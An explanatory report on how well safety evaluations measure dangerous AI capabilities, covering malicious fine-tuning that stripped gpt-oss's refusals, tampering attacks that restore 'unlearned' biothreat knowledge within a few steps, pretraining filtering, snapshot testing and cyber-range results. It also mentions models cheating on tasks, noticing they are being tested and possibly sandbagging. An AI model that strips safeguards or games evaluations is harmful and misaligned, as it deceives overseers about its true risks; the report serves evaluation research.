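A developer can estimate how much an ordinary evaluation misses in a commercial model by testing the model, eliciting its capabilities more strongly and testing it again. Experiments with planted capabilities can't measure this, because nobody knows in advance what a commercial model can do. The second score therefore serves as the reference standard. If it is higher, the first test understated what somebody could get out of the model, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the model already had the skill at the first test.

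### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In this process, which they call malicious fine-tuning, testers act as an attacker who removes the model's refusals and improves its hazardous skills. They assumed the attacker had a large computing budget, good reinforcement learning software, and the expertise to collect training data in a hazardous field.

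Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint with capabilities similar to the released model's. They used two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and one that trained it in a specific field. For biology, the model practised with a web browser on a mixture of existing datasets, expert material and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, it practised with a terminal and a browser on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

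The largest change was on the long-form questions about biological threats, which the release version had refused to answer. The score rose from zero to above the expert baseline. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI, on a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but below o3 on the other in-house biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though part of the training data targeted this weakness. Asking the model many times and taking its most common answer didn't raise its score on the multiple-choice test.

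The cybersecurity results barely changed. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions and a scaffold that chose the best of several next steps, but none of their additional methods raised scores by more than four percentage points. On five cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. The paper suggests that hints led to some successes, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that no model solved any range even with hints. This difference might be because the paper used the near-final checkpoint and the model card used the release version.

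| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before fine-tuning | Frequent on the long-form questions | None |
| Use of the browser | Improved results | Helped in 4% of cases; the model didn't try it in 74% |
| Effect of all the extra training | Large on the long-form questions | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in protocols | Long operations across a network |

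### When a late test misses a capability

If OpenAI had tested only the finished model, with its refusals in place, the long-form biology test would have missed the capability completely, but the cybersecurity tests would have led to nearly the same conclusion as they did after fine-tuning. Testing late in training can therefore miss a capability, but doesn't always.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. Neither could help much with cybersecurity, because the model had never refused those tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It failed there mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work with tools on long tasks, so a little more training of the same kind could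 not help much.

So a late test is most likely to miss a capability if the final training teaches the model to refuse that kind of question, or if the testers leave out a tool that users will have. It will miss less if the model already performs as well as it can on the task. This explanation fits the results, but they come from one model and two fields, so it is hard to say how widely it applies.

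The cybersecurity result also depends on the methods the researchers tried. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, and that in other studies, scaffolds that divide work among several agents improved performance. A better scaffold might prevent many of the failures they describe. The increase from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart report for GPT-4 Turbo came from a better scaffold, without any fine-tuning.

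A score of zero is particularly hard to interpret. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each evaluation. If fine-tuning had raised the success rate on one range from 0.01% to 1% per attempt, 30 independent trials would still have produced no successes 74% of the time, so the evaluation would usually have shown no change despite a hundredfold improvement.

Repeated attempts matter on the easier challenges too, since an attacker can often try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with the formula

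1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how far the attempts are correlated. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the simplest formula for repeated medical tests. With a success rate of 20%, seven independent attempts would bring the chance above 75%. If α were 0.5, it would take 39. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) On the professional challenges, the fitted formula implied that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. The researchers think this might be practical for an attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter one who is trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

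### What the comparison with o3 can support

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers reasoned that if gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it should be below the threshold too.

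For biology, the comparison model was a helpful-only version of o3, which isn't reported to have had the same additional training. This makes the comparison cautious in one respect, since gpt-oss had that advantage and still mostly scored lower. However, the conclusion depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the threshold. If OpenAI under-elicited o3 when it made that judgement, both models could be above the threshold.

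Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models that were already available, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. But they warn that a series of releases that each add a little capability could eventually bring open models to a dangerous level.

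In the original abstract, published with the model in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They end the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, by saying instead that they believe the net new harm from the release is limited.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its methods before the release. METR, which published an account of its review in October 2025, made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them highly urgent. The review covered only whether the fine-tuning experiments could show that an attacker would push gpt-oss past OpenAI's thresholds. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also didn't consider the possibility that an attacker might have more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or that a biology start-up might heavily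 retrain the model and publish the new weights for others to build on.

The recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR first saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the comments.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. METR lists five of seven recommendations on elicitation as implemented, but only two of six on additional evaluations. OpenAI's model card gives different totals because it combines the comments of METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. By that count, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered highly urgent.

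Some changes probably made the test more informative. OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory protocols, reported more clearly which failures came from refusals, and reran a protocol test called ProtocolQA after correcting a version that had overestimated performance. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A small error on that test could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

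But OpenAI didn't publish the cut-offs it used. METR had asked for clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, without disclosing them or how it registered them. Outsiders can compare the published scores with the human baselines, but they can't check whether the scores support the verdict. They also can't tell how close the model came to a positive result, so they can't estimate how much under-elicitation it would take to make the verdict wrong.

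METR suggests that developers publish fixed thresholds or, as a compromise, share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. METR did its own review under a nondisclosure agreement, submitted its post to OpenAI for approval, and removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

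### Methods that hide a capability

Like gpt-oss, other open models lose their refusals easily. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal activity. For every model, including five with additional defences against tampering, at least one attack made it comply with harmful requests while preserving most of its general ability.

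The study required the attacked models to keep most of their ability because some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost much of their competence. Such a model could look safe on a capability test even though it would look dangerous on a refusal test. An evaluator who makes a helpful-only version should therefore check that the training hasn't damaged the skill being measured.

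Unlearning is meant to go further than refusal training by removing knowledge from a model after pretraining. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the resulting models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology related to biothreats, then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts and with tampering. The table shows four of the methods. Guessing would score about 0.25.

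| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best attack by prompt | Best attack by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking (representation rerouting) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who could only prompt the circuit-broken model would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of the subject, but tampering recovered 91% of the score it had lost in unlearning. For seven of the eight methods, the best tampering attack brought the score back to between 0.57 and 0.71. The exception was Tamper Attack Resistance, which had damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble producing fluent text, so its resistance is not very impressive.

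These attacks also needed little training. Che and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 16 steps and at most 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. These results fit well with earlier work, cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that describes safety fine-tuning as a behavioural "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model.

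Fine-tuning may help to evaluate closed models too. Che and colleagues compared attacks on 65 versions of the Llama model. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. On 60, it did at least as well as a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what users might elicit with prompts nobody has invented yet. However, the experiment used only one family of fairly small models, and fine-tuning did worse than the private attack on five versions, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

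### Methods that prevent a capability

If fine-tuning can so easily undo unlearning, a developer might do better to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For some models, they first removed documents related to biothreats. The strongest filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

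The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The models still resisted this attack, while earlier defences applied after pretraining typically failed within several hundred steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) summarises the result as a tenfold improvement in robustness over the best of those defences.

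Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An evaluator who tested these models without a search tool could therefore underestimate what they can do with one. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using such a passage, so the two methods complemented each other. However, no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt. They note that a model's ability to use search results may add only limited danger, because a person with a search tool could find the information without the model.

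Weak filtering may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, with no clear effect on the model's performance in biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering gave uneven protection in a model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge about close relatives of the training examples, but recovered much less about distant ones. A filter may therefore need to remove a whole area of related material to be effective, which increases the loss of legitimate uses.

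Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering was easier to undo than O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Some models learned only from filtered text. Others also received periodic updates during pretraining that made them worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict new medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

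For the largest models, filtering alone held up for only about 0.1 million tokens. Unlearning after filtered pretraining held up for 0.15 million, and suppression during pretraining for 2.09 million, about 20 times as long as filtering alone. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, although even the largest models in the study were very small by current standards.

Filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but held up through 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues'. Model size can't explain the difference in any simple way, because O'Brien and colleagues' attack was still about 100 times larger relative to the amount of pretraining text. The measures of success probably matter more. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, which can improve as the model learns their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested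 answers to questions, which require particular facts. If this explanation is right, predicting text is a poor guide to whether a dangerous capability has returned, and Glarou and Jaggi's figures are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much training an attacker would need.

| Method | Result with prompts alone | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Low scores wherever the model refuses | Refusals mostly disappear and ability remains |
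| Unlearning after pretraining | Close to guessing | Most of the lost score returns within 16 steps |
| Filtering the pretraining text | Low, unless the prompt supplies the information | Knowledge stays low after 10,000 steps, but prediction of text in the field recovers quickly |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | Low in small models | Recovery takes about 20 times as much text as after filtering alone |

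The first two methods mainly hide a capability. A late test that relies on prompts will miss it, and an attacker with the weights can recover it. Filtering comes closer to preventing the capability, so a low score on a filtered model is more likely to be a true negative. But claims that a defence resists fine-tuning need independent testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack them, the best defences last only several hundred steps.

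### Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it

In all these comparisons, the model may have lacked the skill at first and learned it during fine-tuning. The first test's negative result would then be correct under the definition of possessing a capability, and counting it as a miss would understate that test's sensitivity.

The objection is partly right for gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues say that the gains in biology came partly from increased ability. They also report results for a version given only anti-refusal training, which rewards compliance and isn't designed to teach biology. An improvement at that stage is good evidence that refusals had hidden a capability, while one that appears only after training on biology datasets could reflect either a hidden capability or a newly learned one.

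The amount of training a model needs to score well gives some indication of whether it already had the knowledge. In Che and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on 128 or fewer examples restored most of the score on a broad set of biology questions. The text came from biology papers, and so few papers can hardly contain the answers to most of the questions. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked the knowledge after over 600 times as many training steps. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring excess description length, which would quantify this comparison.

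If performance jumps after one training step, the model probably already had most of what it needed, whereas learning is more likely if performance climbs steadily over thousands of steps. But a quick jump can also come from test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model could rise from 25% to 46% without knowing any more biology. This couldn't explain scores of 65% or more by itself, but it could account for part of the recovery. To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

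Comparing against a control that never had the skill gives stronger evidence, and the filtered models can serve as that control. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both circuit-broken and filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology questions. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of biothreats, while the filtered models didn't improve. The articles are very unlikely to have taught specialised biology to only one group, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge, and almost any further training was enough to make it usable again.

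The same design could separate learning from recovery when the training does contain relevant facts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suppressed model rises from 25% to 65% after fine-tuning on biology, and a filtered control rises from 25% to 30% after the same training. Then about 5 points of the suppressed model's 40-point gain came from learning and 35 from recovery. This assumes that both models learn new facts equally fast. A model with hidden background knowledge would probably learn faster, so the 35 points may include some new learning.

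Few developers could use such a control on their largest models, because they would have to pretrain a second model without the relevant text. OpenAI had no filtered and unfiltered pair for gpt-oss, so it used o4-mini for comparison, a rough substitute because the models differ in other ways. Developers could still run the experiment on smaller models to learn which kinds of fine-tuning mostly reveal existing skills and which teach new ones.

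Whether fine-tuning revealed the skill or taught it matters most for judging the earlier evaluation. If the model already had the skill, the testers needed better elicitation. But if fine-tuning taught it, better prompts would not have found it, and the testers' mistake was not testing what the model could do after an attacker trained it.

### Elicitation without training

It is easier to tell whether elicitation revealed a capability or taught it when the score changes but the model's weights don't. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments in which the model has to work out what to do. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, which affect how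 the model keeps track of earlier material during a long task.

A difference of 37 points would matter on a benchmark that tested a dangerous capability, which this one doesn't. With a cut-off of 80%, the same model would test negative with the first harness and positive with the second. The difference involved no later training, and both results appeared on the day OpenAI began to release the model.

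The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models because the standard harness is the same for every developer, which is sensible for a ranking. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score is usually the better estimate, provided that users can get the same features, because an attacker has no reason to choose the standard harness. The second harness may do part of the work itself, in which case the higher score measures the model and software together, but an attacker would also use them together.

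METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that scoring can matter as much as elicitation. The same recorded attempts gave a time horizon of either about 11 hours or about 24 times that, depending only on how METR counted cheating.

This complicates before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a better scaffold helps a model find both honest solutions and ways to cheat. If cheating counts as failure, the measured ability could fall even though the model can do more. If it counts as success, the measured gain could be largely cheating. Testers should choose the scoring rule before they compare the two versions, and report how often the model cheated in each. They could also rerun the affected tasks with the loophole closed to see whether the model can do them honestly.

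## Tests repeated during training

If testers run the same evaluation on several checkpoints, they can see whether an ability is still growing and whether safety training has begun to hide it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a developer makes a helpful-only version and a safety-trained version at three stages of training. All six versions take the same hacking test, on which the cut-off is 50%:

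| Stage | Helpful-only | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 25% | 23% |
| Late | 40% | 12% |

Someone who tested only the late safety-trained version would measure 12% and conclude that the model was far below the cut-off. The full series shows that ability has risen by 15 points per stage and that safety training now hides most of it. If one more similar stage remains, the developer can expect ability to reach about 55%, which is above the cut-off.

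The trend across earlier checkpoints predicts the final score poorly when the last stage of training differs from the earlier ones. If the developer finishes with reinforcement learning on long tasks in a terminal, the hacking score might jump to 70%. Testing more of the earlier checkpoints wouldn't reveal the jump, because none of them has the new skill. The developer has to test again after the last stage, and preferably put a helpful-only copy through that stage too, since the release candidate may refuse to use the new skill in a test.

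### Forecasting a skill before it appears

Trends are also of little use when scores stay at chance for a long time and then climb quickly, a pattern researchers call emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when this would happen using only models that still scored at about chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task reveals the skill in weaker models than prompting does, and that fine-tuning on more examples reveals it in even weaker models.

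They measured a model's general strength by its pretraining loss, *L*, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. A stronger model has a lower loss. They then described the score on a task as

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

*B* is the score at chance, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to improve, and *A* is how steeply it improves after that. Fine-tuning on more examples raises *E*, so a weaker model is good enough. For *D* examples, they fitted

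*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In a hypothetical example, the skill appears at a loss of 2.11 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, at 2.05 after 1,000 and at 1.98 after 250. A curve fitted to these values gives a loss of 1.78 for a prompt with five examples. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.90 would therefore fail when prompted, but the developer could expect prompting to work once the loss had fallen by another 0.12.

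Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against the models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Task | Training compute at emergence, relative to the models used for the forecast |
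|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

For a model of fixed size, training compute grows in proportion to the amount of text it has been trained on. A fourfold range would therefore let a developer forecast the end of pretraining from a checkpoint about a quarter of the way through, while a 1.9-fold range would require waiting until about halfway. Snell and colleagues say this falls far short of the thousandfold range that OpenAI demonstrated for skills that had already begun to improve. They also had one failed forecast on GSM8K between two successful ones.

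APPS, a programming benchmark, was a harder case. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of its problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this prediction without a much larger model trained on the same data.

A more serious limit for dangerous-capability evaluations is that the forecast can't account for what later reinforcement learning will add, because pretraining loss is the equation's only measure of the model. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and that the forecasts may not transfer to models trained in other ways, such as on another model's outputs. Many of the models that evaluators now worry about are agents trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

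Small gains after fine-tuning can be misleading too. A model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training set scores 2.6% without doing any mathematics, so Snell and colleagues added an optional term to the equation to account for such gains. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a skill or brings out one that is already there. In either case, if an attacker can fine-tune the model, the relevant loss is the one at which the skill appears after fine-tuning.

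Some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for near misses, makes steady progress look sudden. A tester can instead track the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which may rise before accuracy does. But when Snell and colleagues tracked this probability on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, they still saw a jump.

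### Sudden changes within a training run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks inside models for warning of a new capability. It examines five versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, as they learn to copy a repeated random sequence. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the advantage on repeated sequences was only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats. A behavioural test at the earlier checkpoint would have given almost no sign of the increase.

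An internal signal did give some warning. Copying relies on a component that attends to the previous token, and at the earlier checkpoint this component was already about ten times as active as its baseline. In four of the five versions, an alarm based on this component went off before the best possible alarm based on loss, and in no version did it go off after the skill had appeared. However, researchers knew which component to monitor because they already understood how models copy sequences. It is much less clear what they would monitor for attacking a network or repairing a virology protocol.

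When a skill emerges can also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models of the same size that started from different random values. The same skill emerged at different points in training, and in some of the smallest models it never emerged. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average, and all ten models solved a simple repetition task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. A developer who repeats a training run therefore can't assume that a skill will appear at the same checkpoint.

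All five versions in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* changed at about the same point, which seems to contradict this. But they shared the same training settings, and each was trained only once. The amount of training also doubled between the two checkpoints, so smaller differences in timing could easily go undetected.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used a binary search to find when a skill emerged. The search tests a checkpoint in the middle of training, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats this on the other half. Eight tests are enough to search 154 checkpoints. This works only if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it, which the paper confirmed for its models. Safety training can break this assumption. If a late checkpoint refuses a task that an earlier one completed, the search will continue in the wrong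 half, so developers should run it on helpful-only versions.

### Anthropic's snapshots

Anthropic first used its current process for testing snapshots on Claude Sonnet 3.7, then continued it for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to the May 2025 system card for the latter two models, Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidates. It generally repeated every evaluation on each snapshot. Where possible, it also tested each one with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons longer before answering.

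Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological and nuclear topics, and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores and compiled them into a report for the chief executive, the board and others involved in the decision on safeguards, who also considered the trend during training. The public card gives results for the final model unless otherwise specified, so readers may see lower scores than those used in the decision. Anthropic's account of the process doesn't include figures for how far the snapshots differed.

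The combined scores may not match any single snapshot, because one can be best at biology and another at hacking. Combining them is a cautious way to judge a threat that needs both skills. Luck also inflates the highest score. If six equally able snapshots each take a 100-question test with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 56%. Anthropic could correct for this by retesting the top-scoring snapshot on new questions.

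In September 2025, Anthropic used the same kinds of snapshot and the same scoring rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested the best-performing snapshots in both thinking modes and ran agent tasks several times on each snapshot. Repeated runs matter for agent tasks because one early mistake can ruin an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

The process for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, again included all these kinds of snapshot. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the 1,000 transcripts Anthropic checked for refusals and sandbagging came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Such a check is most useful when the developer reports the results by snapshot. For example, if the grader flagged 2% of transcripts, all from one of four equally represented snapshots, the rate for that snapshot would be 8%.

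Anthropic reported Opus 5's highest score on each automated biological test. In the September 2026 influence-campaign test, Anthropic found the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though METR was uncertain. If the early version couldn't do this, the weaker release probably can't either, but a finding that the early version could might not have applied to the release.

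Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model's research skills to keep it below the company's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. He has no direct evidence, and training on other tasks could also have weakened these skills. He also notes that METR's separate estimate that AI speeds up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times was for a later internal model. A developer releasing one model may already be using a more capable one, which tests of the released model don't cover.

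Comparing snapshots may also help when models recognise tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. If this suspicion grows during training, an earlier snapshot might give a more natural result. A fall in score from one helpful-only snapshot to the next would then be a reason to check the transcripts for signs of changed behaviour. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, so it isn't limited to situations that look like tests.

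### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published figures for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's main test was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

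The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but with only ten attempts per checkpoint, this doesn't establish that the newer one was better. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the checkpoints were equally able. In that case, the 9 successes were equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 20 attempts, which gives 167,960 possible combinations. In 62,120 of these, the split is at least as uneven as 3 to 6. The probability is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

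The 95% confidence intervals also overlap widely, from 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this range alone, and an exact test that combines both ranges gives about 0.07. The newer checkpoint was therefore fairly likely to be better, but the evidence is weaker than the change from "never completed" to "completed" suggests.

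The April result for Cooling Tower could also have been a false negative. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts 11% of the time. AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the conventional IT part of the range. Rerunning the old checkpoint would help show whether later training added the skill or the first ten attempts were unlucky.

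When there are few attempts, the number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full successes. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A checkpoint that regularly reaches step 30 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 5, but a pass-or-fail measure counts both as failures.

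Both checkpoints might have done better with more than the 100 million tokens AISI allowed per attempt. In April, the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of frontier capabilities. For a safety decision, the newer result is the better guide to what the model can do, even though it doesn't prove that the older checkpoint was weaker.

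### The dispute over OpenAI's tests in April 2025

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the testing was less thorough and lacked resources. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI then continued to develop.

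OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated testing had saved time. OpenAI revised its framework for these evaluations that month.

Whether "nearly identical" is reassuring depends on what OpenAI compared. Two versions separated by very little training can still differ greatly on one skill. In an extreme case, most of Che and colleagues' models regained much of their suppressed biology knowledge after a single step of fine-tuning. Similar scores on general benchmarks wouldn't rule out such a difference either, because a hazardous skill can change while the average stays the same.

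The most direct evidence would come from running the same hazardous-capability tests on the checkpoint and the released model, with the same tools, prompts and scoring. If each version succeeds about half the time, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 770 independent attempts per version. With ten attempts per version, the margin is about 44 points. OpenAI would also need to describe the training between the two versions, because reinforcement learning on hacking tasks is more worrying than the same amount of training on the tone of answers.

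Developers can repeat automated tests on the final model much more easily than expert red-teaming or uplift trials. A developer could therefore reasonably run the red-teaming and trials on a late checkpoint, then use automated tests to look for changes afterwards. If the automated scores rose, the developer would have to consider repeating the red-teaming and trials. This approach would miss new skills that the automated tests don't cover.

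Even if the checkpoint and the final model were identical, testers might not have had enough time to elicit what the model could do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for misuse tests but had done so only with older, less capable ones. In its o3-mini safety report, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models.

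The change from six months to a few days is hard to interpret on its own, because automation can save a lot of time. A record of the testers' best score after each day would be more informative. If the score stopped rising well before the deadline, more days with the same methods would probably have added little. If it was still rising on the last day, the published result understated what the model could do.

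## Capabilities found after the scheduled tests

Testers who continue until a model's scores stop rising have exhausted only the methods they know. After a release, many other people try new prompts, tools and scaffolds on the same model, and some of these work better than anything the testers had. People can also discover capabilities by accident, when a model does something during training or a test that nobody asked it to do.

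### Gains from later methods

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published methods for improving a model after its initial training and sorts them into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among many candidate answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. They scored a model trained with compute *C* using the new method, then estimated the compute *C′* that a model without the method would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, if a browser raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without a browser would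 need five times the training compute to score 55%, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and it beat the much larger GPT-3 on some benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

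| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
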